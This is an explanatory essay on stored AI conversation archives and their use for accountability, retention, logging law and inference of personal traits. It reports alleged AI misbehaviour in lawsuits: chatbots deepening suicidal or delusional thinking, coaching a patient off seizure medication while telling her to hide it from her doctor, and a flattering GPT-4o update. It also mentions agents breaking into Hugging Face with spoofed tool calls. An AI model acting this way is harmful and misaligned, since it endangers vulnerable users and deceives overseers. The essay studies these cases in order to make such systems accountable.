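# Archives of Intimate AI Conversations: Accountability, Surveillance and Manipulation

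## What these archives are and how the argument about them runs

A conversation archive is a stored record of a person's exchanges with one or more AI systems, kept after the conversations end. The systems include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps such as Replika, which play the part of a friend or partner, and agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies keep these archives to run, personalise and improve their products. Some researchers in AI governance want records of what AI systems do so that investigators have evidence if a system harms someone slowly, over months of conversation. That evidence consists largely of what the person confided to the system.

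In an invented case, Marta, who is 41 and newly separated, spends most evenings for two years typing to a companion app about her marriage, her sleep and her quarrels with her sister. She asks a general chatbot practical questions, many of them about her thyroid medication. A shopping agent reorders her household goods and suggests other products. At the start she trusts her doctor and sees her sister every week. Two years later she has stopped the medication, spends a good part of her salary on supplements and no longer speaks to her sister. She cannot point to a conversation that changed her mind. Any of the three systems may have contributed, and so may the separation, a podcast or a friend at work.

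Suppose Marta complains to a regulator, who wants to know whether one of the systems changed her views. This is a question of attribution, or which system, and which company behind it, contributed to a change in a person or to a harm. The companion app's transcript might show replies that encouraged the break with her sister. It would not show that the chatbot had cast doubt on the medication three weeks earlier, or that the shopping agent had begun listing supplements first. The regulator would need the histories from all three systems on one timeline, starting before her views began to shift.

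Marta's case would be one of cumulative influence, a change in someone's beliefs, feelings or conduct produced by many interactions, none decisive alone. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how people and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, describes a message's influence by how strong it is when the message is read and how quickly it fades. The effects build up if the influence lasts until the next such message, and otherwise die away. Suppose, for illustration, that each message pushes a belief by one unit and that a share *r* of the accumulated push survives until the next message. Over a long run the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*), which is 10 units if *r* is 0.9 and 1.25 if *r* is 0.2. A regulator who read any single message would find a push of one unit in both cases. Marta's messages also shape the replies she gets, so a record of the system's outputs alone would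 leave out half of the process.

None of this establishes that long use of chatbots does harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a service observes a user, infers something, adapts what it presents and receives another response. The paper cautions that research on social media does not establish that repeated AI interaction is necessarily harmful. Marta's story is possible, but the comparison with social media does not show how common it might be.

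### What a record can contain, and who holds it

The regulator's timeline would draw on several layers of data held by different custodians. A custodian is any party that has a copy of the records.

The most obvious layer is the raw transcript, which contains the words, images and voice messages from both sides. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, can see all of it by default but may choose not to store it out of respect for privacy. An outside shop or service sees only the requests that reach it. The supplement seller therefore has Marta's order, while the agent's deployer can have both the order and the exchange that led to it. Sometimes other companies also receive the conversation. According to its *Privacy Policy*, the companion app Replika takes steps to minimise and de-identify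 conversation data, then sends it to outside companies whose AI models generate the replies. Their contracts with Replika require them to delete the data promptly after processing.

Metadata is information about a conversation other than its content, such as its time, the device and the place. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers the company's chatbot and assistant, lists device settings, IP addresses, general location and interaction logs, and on phones also call and message logs, contacts and installed apps. Metadata alone can be revealing. For example, a list of session times would show that Marta opened her companion app at two in the morning on forty nights in a row.

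A derived profile is a set of traits, conditions or preferences that a company computes from conversations and stores separately. A chatbot's saved memory of a user is one example. Replika's help page *Profile Information* explains that users can view and remove the facts the app has saved about them, their pets and the people in their lives. Marta's sister may therefore appear in the archive even if she has never opened the app. Gemini's Memory feature draws on past chats to generate what Google calls personalized insights, and it may use sensitive information from those chats. Derived profiles are useful to someone investigating influence because what a system has saved about Marta could help explain why it recommended one thing over another.

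A company can usually tell from its own logs which system produced an output, but outsiders need an agent identifier, a label attached to an AI system's outputs that shows which system, and possibly whose, produced them. Chan and colleagues proposed several forms, including a watermark in an image and a short header in a request that an agent sends to another service. The label might show only that some agent was involved, or it might identify a particular agent and carry a card listing its goals, tools, developer and user. With such labels, the shops that Marta's agent deals with would also hold part of the record, and any label that names the user is itself personal data.

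The last ingredient is linkage, which means identifying records from different systems as the same person's and joining them. If three companies run Marta's three systems, none of them has her whole history by default, but she can combine it herself. Google lets people import chats and saved memory from other AI platforms, stores them with their Gemini activity and may use them to train its models. Advertising links less information. Where the law and the user's choices allow, Replika shares purchase events with Meta, Google and a measurement firm, along with a scrambled account identifier that lets them recognise that several events concern one person. In some regions it also shares a scrambled email address, which they can match to an account they hold. It gives them no conversation content. Regulators link records too. Chan and colleagues cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission,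 which collects identifying information on traders above a set volume to combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

### How long companies keep conversations

The retention period is how long a custodian keeps a record before deleting it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the consumer versions of the chatbot Claude, set out the retention rules for ordinary users, as do Google and Replika.

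| Company and version of its policy | An ordinary chat the user leaves in place | Deleted or temporary chats | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | No time limit | Deleted chats: removal within 30 days. Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified and separated from the account; data under security or legal obligations |
| Google, March and May 2026 | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Chats seen by human reviewers: up to 3 years |
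| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed limit | Deleted chats: removal within 30 days | De-identified training data: up to 5 years, if the user allows training. Chats flagged as violations: up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7 |
| Replika, autumn 2026 | Text: 24 months. Photos, video and voice: 12 months | Profile and memories: removal within 60 days of the account's closing | Memories, diary and preferences: as long as the account exists |

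These periods don't suit either side of the dispute very well. If Marta used Gemini on its default setting and complained after two years, the records from the first six months, which would show her views before they shifted, would already be deleted. On Replika's schedule, her oldest text messages would be expiring just as she complained, but the memories drawn from them would remain. The regulator might find a stored note that her sister belittles her and be unable to check whether Marta wrote this herself or the app's replies had led her to it.

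Deletion also has limits. If a human reviewer has seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years even if the user deletes the chat, but disconnects it from her account. This gives Marta some protection, but it also makes the copy nearly useless for her complaint, because nobody can easily identify it as hers. Companies can also change how long they keep chats. Anthropic (2025) told users it was extending retention to five years for those who allow training, and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose. Outsiders can override a company's rules, as a court did when it made OpenAI preserve even deleted chats. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

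### The argument in steps

The worry about using such archives for accountability has a simple structure.

1. To attribute a cumulative change in a person to an AI system, an investigator needs records that are detailed, linked across systems and long-lived. (Empirical, though it depends partly on how much proof attribution demands.)
2. Records of that kind describe the person's inner life. (Empirical.)
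3. Whoever obtains the records can use them, including to influence the person they describe. (Empirical.)
4. Therefore a safeguard against manipulation can supply the means for it. (The conclusion.)

The fullest defence of the need for detailed, linked and long-lived records is in work on activity logs, which record an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions for later review. Chan and colleagues argue that some effects of agents appear late and are visible only across many cases. Logs may therefore have to be kept longer than the agent that produced them, and investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents when one continues the other's work. Chan and colleagues infer this from the nature of the problem and do not test whether shorter records would be inadequate for tracing an actual change in a person to its cause.

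The claim could be wrong because full records may not be needed. Tests on a system, or statistics over thousands of users, might expose a tendency to isolate people from their families without anyone opening Marta's history. Full records may also show less than the claim assumes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, notes that a log can record events in order without showing whether a stored memory influenced an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds a similar gap in developers' records, where a tool history may establish that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. The paper concludes that retaining everything does not close this gap and creates surveillance risks. It recommends limits on what records are used for, who can access them and how long they are kept, as well as a way to extract only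 the evidence that a dispute requires.

The least contested step in the argument is that the records describe users' inner lives, and researchers test it directly by studying what users disclose. Replika itself acknowledges in its policy that the nature of companion conversations may lead users to share information about their health, sex life, religion or politics, though it instructs them not to.

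The claim about use raises two separate questions, whether other parties obtain the records and what the records enable them to do. Much of the concern is about secondary use, which means using a record for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. In a short summary with the same title as the paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan warns that those who collect information on agents could use it for excessive surveillance or sell it inappropriately. Company policies offer some protection, though some are firmer than others. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Replika rules out using conversation content for advertising, but its policy allows it to share users' information with a buyer of the business, including in a bankruptcy. Whether having someone's conversations makes a message more persuasive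 to that person is a question for experiments, and the argument must show that it does if it is to cover manipulation as well as exposure.

Because the conclusion is only about what can happen, one realistic case would be enough to establish it. Showing that the hazard is large, or that a regulator should do without the records, would take evidence about frequency and severity on both sides and a judgement about how to weigh them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) reach much the same position in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026 where thirty experts discussed the risks of AI agents. They hold that the logs accountability requires may themselves be a form of surveillance, which they call a traceability paradox, and that engineering alone cannot resolve it. Their example is a medical agent whose errors someone must be able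 to audit from a trail full of intimate patient details. A workshop like this can gather informed opinion, but it cannot measure how often auditors or anyone else misuse such a trail.

### Archives that exist already and archives a duty would add

A duty to keep Marta's conversations for investigators adds little to what a thief or a court could obtain if the company already holds them for its own purposes. But if the company would otherwise have deleted them, a thief or a court could obtain them only because of the duty.

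Many of these records already exist. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, an analysis of six leading developers' privacy policies, found that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default and that some keep the data indefinitely. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Of these, 87% reported that their organisation automatically records information about its system, and 74% gave monitoring or improving performance as a reason for keeping records. Respondents were recruited through an online platform and worked with systems for hiring, purchasing and logistics, among others, so the figures describe record-keeping in general more than the practices of chatbot companies.

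The same survey found that in 16% of cases the organisation had to record something it would have preferred not to, for legal or contractual reasons for instance. Only 18% of respondents regarded re-use of the data as a concern. Chappidi and colleagues also expect outside requirements to build on record-keeping that organisations set up for themselves. If so, the regulator and the product team may rely on the same copy, and a duty to keep it longer for one would also keep it longer for the other.

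Some additional records are required by law. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that regulators can verify whether a system operated as intended. The requirement does not cover every chatbot. Companies can also add records voluntarily. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect from 9 June 2026, business customers who previously used Claude with no data retention must accept 30 days of retention to use the company's most capable models. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping that one succeeds. By default, no employee can read the retained text, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot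 alter.

Anthropic is looking for users who misuse its models, whereas Marta's regulator would be looking for a model that misled its user. Both need to find patterns across many exchanges. For Anthropic, 30 days of records may be enough to catch a burst of hostile prompts, but the same period would cover about a twenty-fourth of Marta's two years. The companies in her case probably already have most of the recent transcripts. A duty written for her would add the older material, the labels on each system's outputs and the link between the three histories.

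## What the records are worth for holding AI companies to account

Suppose the regulator in Marta's case obtains the histories of all three systems. To turn that text into a finding about a company, an investigator would work roughly like this:

1. Collect both sides of the conversations, the saved memories, and a note of which version of each system wrote each reply.
2. Put everything in order of time.
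3. Link the three accounts to one person, so that a remark in one app appears beside a purchase in another.
4. Look for a change in the person and date it.
5. Compare that date with what each system had said up to then.
6. Test rival causes, such as the separation or the podcast.

Collecting, ordering and linking are mostly clerical, though a company can make them hard by withholding its copy of the records. The other steps take judgement, as shown by the lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns linked to ChatGPT, whose claims are unproven. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated a group of these suits so that the parties could share evidence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports 12. In August,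 according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

### Dating a change and comparing it with the system

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their amended complaint uses his chat history to track changes over time, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen suicide victim's memorial* (2025). His daily chats rose from dozens in January 2025 to 300 in April, the month he died, and the share with self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%, or about 51 chats a day. The family alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules in February by taking suicide prevention off its list of disallowed content and only advising the model to take care in risky situations.

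The share is more informative than the count, because heavier use alone would raise the count for every topic. But the figures still have at least two possible explanations. The looser rule may have let ChatGPT continue discussing a subject it would previously have shut down, and those conversations may have deepened Adam's despair. Or he may have been getting worse for other reasons and raised the subject more often. The transcript can help an investigator decide between these explanations by showing who raised the subject each time and whether ChatGPT's replies to similar messages changed after February. Other users' records from the same months would help more. If OpenAI changed the rule for everyone at once, a jump across many users would be hard to explain by anything in Adam's life.

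The suit over Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental drug overdose at 19, also compares the chatbot before and after a change. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports his parents' claim that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use, then began to discuss interactions and dosing after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. Because the user is the same, a log that names the model behind each reply would be fairly good evidence that the new model behaved differently. It would still be weaker than an experiment, because Nelson may have learned to rephrase his questions and, according to the filing, ChatGPT had saved details of his substance use in its memory. An investigator could separate these explanations by putting his old questions to both models, with and without the saved memory. OpenAI says the version he used is no longer available,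 so the test is possible only if the company has kept a copy.

### Testing rival causes

OpenAI used the same chat history in its defense against the Raines. In a November 2025 filing, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a "full reading" shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Adam told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, that people he turned to for help had ignored him, and that he had increased the dose of a medication that worsened his depression. OpenAI also accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively. The logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

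If the count is right, ChatGPT made the referrals, but the count doesn't show what else ChatGPT said in each conversation. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then carry on with the subject. The early onset is evidence that Adam was vulnerable before he used ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why he died in April 2025. The details about his life also come from what a distressed teenager typed. Confirming the medication would require a prescription record, and only the people around him could say whether they had ignored him.

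Testing other possible causes therefore requires investigating beyond the logs, and this often involves people who never used the system. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment, Storyboard18 reports.

How much evidence an investigator needs depends on the standard of proof. A plaintiff in a US civil case generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. California juries ask whether a product was a substantial factor in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it usually does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. According to the Nelson complaint, California law also bars an AI company from defending itself by arguing that the chatbot caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove that the product caused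 the harm.

One person's history cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, but statistics on comparable people can give a starting estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in every 10,000 people like Marta break with a sibling within two years, and that the figure among users of her companion app is 45. If the two groups are comparable and the app only adds breaks, it accounts for 15 of the 45. If users have *R* times the risk of non-users, the share of users' cases due to the app is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is a third in this example, where *R* is 1.5. The share exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2. Marta's transcript could then raise the estimate if it showed that the app had urged the break for weeks, or lower it if it showed that she arrived with her mind made up.

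Logs come closest to proving a cause when the chain of events is short and other records confirm the steps. The complaint over Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy who died at 31 in February 2026, describes such a chain. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that cut her seizure medication to zero over about 25 days and told her not to mention it to her doctor. The post-mortem found the drug at a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. Her neurologist told a newspaper that he would not have considered taking her off it. The chat contains the plan, the blood test is evidence that she reduced the dose, and the neurologist's view makes it unlikely that the idea came from him. Some patients who take their medication also die suddenly, so the court will still need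 medical evidence. Marta also stopped a medication, but no system gave her a schedule, and the regulator would have to reconstruct how she gradually lost trust in her doctor.

Some claims depend more on what the company knew than on influence. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for violating its rules on violent content. OpenAI did not tell the police because it judged that the material did not meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk. The province is suing for negligence. Dated logs and the company's own flags could establish most of what OpenAI had seen by June 2025, but the chats alone cannot show whether an earlier warning would have prevented the attack.

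### What transcripts show across many users

Lawsuits arise from the worst outcomes, so they are weak evidence of how a system usually behaves. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation to estimate how three chatbots respond when a user is vulnerable. Users of Replika and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, donated 553 transcripts, and the researchers kept 145 after removing role-play and very short exchanges. Another 386 transcripts came from a separate four-week study in which 110 participants talked weekly to a chatbot with memory between sessions, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

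The researchers sorted each user turn into one of five states, such as internal distress or expressing a significant belief, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement. They then estimated the probability of each type of reply in each state. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response to distress.

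In the finding closest to Marta's case, GPT-4.1 became less likely over time to ask a follow-up question when participants expressed internal distress. The estimated probability fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Over the same period, it more often set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. It seldom challenged what they said. The mix of user states did not detectably shift from week to week, and the decline remained when the researchers held that mix at its first-week values. Subtler changes in what people disclosed could still have contributed.

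No single conversation would have revealed this, so the study is good evidence that linked records can expose a gradual change in a system. It doesn't show that the change harmed anyone, because it describes the replies without measuring their effects on participants. Chu and colleagues write that their estimates support claims about how systems respond but don't explain why. Volunteers chose which Replika and Character.AI transcripts to donate, and comparisons between groups of users are mostly exploratory because some groups are very small.

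The language model Gemini labelled the full set, and two of the authors checked 300 exchanges. Overall, Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but it found only 29% to 34% of the replies they had classed as pushback, boundary-setting or referral. Investigators who used a model with the same weakness to read a large archive would badly undercount the kind of referral that OpenAI relies on in the Raine case.

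### What researchers want companies to keep

Besides identifiers and activity logs, Chan and colleagues propose real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's activity and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule. Nobody has to store the conversation afterwards. They compare it to a messaging app that filters out harmful messages but keeps no chat log. Such a filter can act only on what it recognises at that moment. It might catch a reply that tells Marta to hide something from her doctor, but it would probably let through forty mildly sceptical remarks about her tablets if they came one at a time.

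This is why Chan and colleagues also propose logs, to detect effects that emerge late or only across many cases, such as the psychological and social effects of agents that mediate or replace human communication. They would scale the detail of a log to the risk of the activity, from high-level summaries or samples to a full record. They also suggest logging how an agent manages its memory, which for Marta's companion app would show when the app saved and used the note about her sister. They present these as options that need more research and do not call for companies to adopt them immediately.

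*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records would help investigators find each kind of cause behind an incident. System factors lie in how a company built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions, and investigators find them in technical documentation and change logs. Contextual factors lie in the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a misleading web page, and investigators find them in the prompts and retrieved text. Cognitive errors are visible failures in handling a task, such as overlooking a crucial input. The agent's written reasoning can expose these errors, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

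Even with full internal records, the cause of a model's behaviour may remain uncertain. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to produce the flattery. A transcript would have recorded the flattery but not its cause. To find the cause, an investigator needs the change logs and access to the same model version.

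They recommend that companies keep complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period. Each entry would include a time, a location, anonymised user and session identifiers, and a label for the model. A company would extend the period if someone opened an investigation, and in riskier settings, it would keep logs longer from the start. Incident reports could contain a redacted log, with a fuller version available to investigators on request.

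This suits an event that someone notices quickly, such as an agent leaking a file, but not Marta's case, because nothing happens in the first month that would prompt anyone to extend the period. The paper cites existing practice, including Anthropic's 30 days, as a model for the initial period. That would leave her regulator with only the last month of records. The longer period for riskier settings might help, but the paper's examples are financial decisions, online purchases and weapons-related content. These would cover the shopping agent more clearly than the companion app, where she discussed her marriage and her sister.

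### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems in their work. Other EU or national law can alter the period. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed in July 2026 and will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

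The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, exams and policing, but not companionship. An ordinary companion chatbot therefore falls outside the logging duties, as do the general chatbot and the shopping agent in Marta's case. But a companion that infers emotions from a user's voice could count as emotion recognition, which is on the list, and one sold as a medical device could be covered through product law. Even then, Article 12 concerns events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and does not expressly require a full transcript.

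The Act has a separate rule for the general-purpose models that chatbots are built on. According to Ezell and colleagues, it requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to report serious incidents. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice commits companies to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a company that has deleted the early conversations has less to report.

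### What an investigator loses when the record falls short

An investigator with an incomplete record cannot tell whether something never happened or is in the missing part. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. According to Fortune (2025), the publicly available chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself, and the estate says in its suit that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. The missing chats might include such a conversation, or months of attempts to calm him down, but the estate cannot check because OpenAI holds them.

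A complete record also includes settings that never appear on the screen. The Character.AI transcripts studied by Chu and colleagues lacked the characters' configurations, so nobody could separate the effect of the underlying system from that of a persona someone had written for it. Access to records matters for research as well as for lawsuits. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that the journalist Laura Reiley, whose daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before her death, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Researchers could then study cases where no family sued, though they would still need comparable conversations with people who survived.

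If accounts aren't linked, one person's history can look like two unrelated, milder ones. OpenAI acknowledged that Van Rootselaar used a second account after it closed her first, according to Infobae, which cites an Associated Press report. A reviewer who saw only the second account would not have known why the first was closed. The problem is greater across companies, because the anonymised identifiers that Ezell and colleagues recommend can connect Marta's sessions within one service but won't match those of another unless the companies share a method. If she had run a downloaded model on her own computer, there might be no company with a log to link.

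Long retention preserves a record of what the person was like before the suspected influence began. The parents of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 in April 2026, allege something close to cumulative influence. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for occasional questions about homework, cameras and hiking. In January he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. Records from the earlier years could show that his use and his interests changed abruptly. With only the last 30 days, an investigator would see that he was already preoccupied with death, but not how he became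 so.

The Habib record could also test the family's claim. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the chatbot led Habib into philosophical conversations "unprompted". In LBCI's account, he had already decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked the first question himself. Both accounts can be true if ChatGPT introduced the darker themes later, and a complete transcript would show who introduced each theme. The family says the police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, which weakens some other explanations but cannot exclude a cause that nobody reported.

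Without integrity, either side can dispute that the words are genuine. The company holding the only full copy may be the defendant, and a user can edit a screenshot. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed logs for agents that write software. The signature is a code computed from the record, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the record. It shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. As they point out, it does not show that the record is true or includes every relevant fact, and it does not prevent deletion. They cite a review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and a signature would have preserved those entries along with the genuine ones. In Marta's case,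 a company could sign every conversation it handed over and still leave one out. If she had exported her own copy each month, the regulator could compare the two and find the gap.

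## What can be worked out about a person from their conversations

An investigator reads Marta's chat history to find out what the systems did, but anyone else who holds it can use it to learn about her. Some facts are stated outright, because she told the companion app about her marriage and her sleep. Others have to be inferred, as when a program estimates her age from her interests or her mood from the way she writes. Researchers have tried this kind of inference on real chat histories, and how well it works depends heavily on the trait.

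### From a history to a profile

To build a profile, someone selects messages, runs them through a language model, combines the answers and stores the result.

Selection often means keeping the user's words and dropping the chatbot's. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, did this with the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who were paid to donate them and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers then gave Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download and run, a user's messages in chronological order and prompted it for two or three sentences of reasoning followed by an answer, such as a country.

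The alternative to prompting a language model is to train a classifier on data from people whose traits are already known. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users whose personality test scores they also had. They trained RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model, to predict those scores from the text. Anyone who obtains an archive and has access to a model can try prompting, because it doesn't require known scores.

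A single question about Linux reveals little about the person who asked it, but hundreds of questions can reveal much more. A program can read the whole history at once, or score each conversation and average the scores. It may store the result as a single line, such as "separated, sleeps badly, thyroid condition". This derived profile is far quicker to search than two years of chat.

### What people state outright

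Zaman and Garimella first counted the personal information that users volunteer. Llama flagged such information in 428,865 of the 1,242,109 donated messages, or 34.5%. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% mental state, personality or mood. Physical health and family life accounted for about 4% each, and sex and dating for 2%. People rarely stated their age or gender. Most of the information was context for a request. For example, someone might mention working nights when asking when to take a tablet. The researchers read 200 flagged messages and found that their twenty categories covered all of them, but this is better evidence that the categories are complete than that the 34.5% figure is accurate.

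Half of the users had disclosed personal information by the time they had sent 14% of their messages. They then kept disclosing it at a fairly even rate, and the first half of a history contained on average 52% of its flagged messages. A company that deleted the older half of every history would therefore still hold nearly half of the personal information.

Estimates of how often people disclose health information depend on what researchers count. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations. In roughly 40% of these, the main disclosure was an age, gender or job that the user mentioned to explain a health question, and in another quarter it was diet, exercise, sleep or supplements. Stigmatised conditions, including mental illness, sexually transmitted infections and drug use, made up 8% of these, or about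 1.7% of all conversations. The paper's percentages do not add up exactly, so these figures are approximate.

In Zaman and Garimella's count, physical and mental health together make up under 2% of all messages. The gap between the two papers' figures is partly due to one counting messages and the other counting conversations. A conversation in this dataset has about six user messages, and one mention is enough to count the whole conversation. The papers also use different definitions. Both draw on the same 1,057 donors and use the same model to label the text, so any agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

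*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) gives a figure in between, from a separate sample of 187,093 conversations by 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada. It labelled 16,618 conversations (about 9%) as health and 6,639 (3.5%) as mental health. Everyone in the sample had agreed to share their histories. People with the most to hide may have refused, in which case the true rates are higher.

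### What a model infers once those statements are gone

For their main test, Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama to infer age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. For women, precision is the share of the people Llama labelled as women who really were women. Recall is the share of the actual women whom it labelled as women. The formula is

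F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the score is low if either measure is low. Llama's precision for women was 0.76 and its recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. For men it reached 0.84. A weighted F1 averages the groups according to their size. Because 697 of the 1,057 users were men, the weighted figure for gender is 0.76, which looks respectable even though the model missed half of the women.

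| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical classifier | Llama | Share of a history Llama needed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 70% |

The last column covers only the users for whom Llama settled on the right answer. The median user in this group of donors had sent 427 messages, and 5% of that is about 21. A short retention period would therefore do little to hide someone's country or gender, though it might help hide their age.

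The score for country is less impressive than it looks because Brazilian users tend to write in Portuguese, which is nearly enough to identify their country. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names from the text that Llama read, so some answers may have come from the name of a city or bank left in it. The age result is barely better than the simpler classifier's.

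Llama's errors followed a pattern. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It identified only 53% of the Pakistani users as Pakistani and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's written explanations and found recurring assumptions that people who discussed technical subjects were men, that technically skilled people were Western, that people fluent in English were American and that people with contemporary interests were young. A model's explanations of its answers can be unreliable, but these were consistent with its mistakes. Marta is 41, and Llama put only about a third of people aged 35 to 44 in the right bracket.

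Language models could infer personal attributes before people had long chat histories to analyse. The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats* describes an earlier study at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, that inferred such attributes from Reddit profiles. Search engines also hold comparable material. Zaman and Garimella had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian donors. ChatGPT logs were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Scores for voting preference were low for every source, with a best weighted F1 of 0.52. Because 174 of the 212 donors were men, guessing "man" every time would score about 0.74 for gender, which makes the 0.88 from ChatGPT logs less striking than it sounds.

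For these basic traits, a conversation archive is about as revealing as a search history. Each source was better on different traits, so someone who linked them would probably learn more than from either alone, though the researchers did not test this.

### Why removing names does not make a history anonymous

De-identification finds particular words, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and deletes or replaces them. But much of what identifies a person is spread across the whole text, in the language they write, the subjects they return to and the problems they describe. A filter can delete "I live in São Paulo", but it can't remove the Portuguese without removing the message. It has the same difficulty with Marta, because her quarrels with her sister and her doubts about her medication describe her and are also the evidence the regulator needs.

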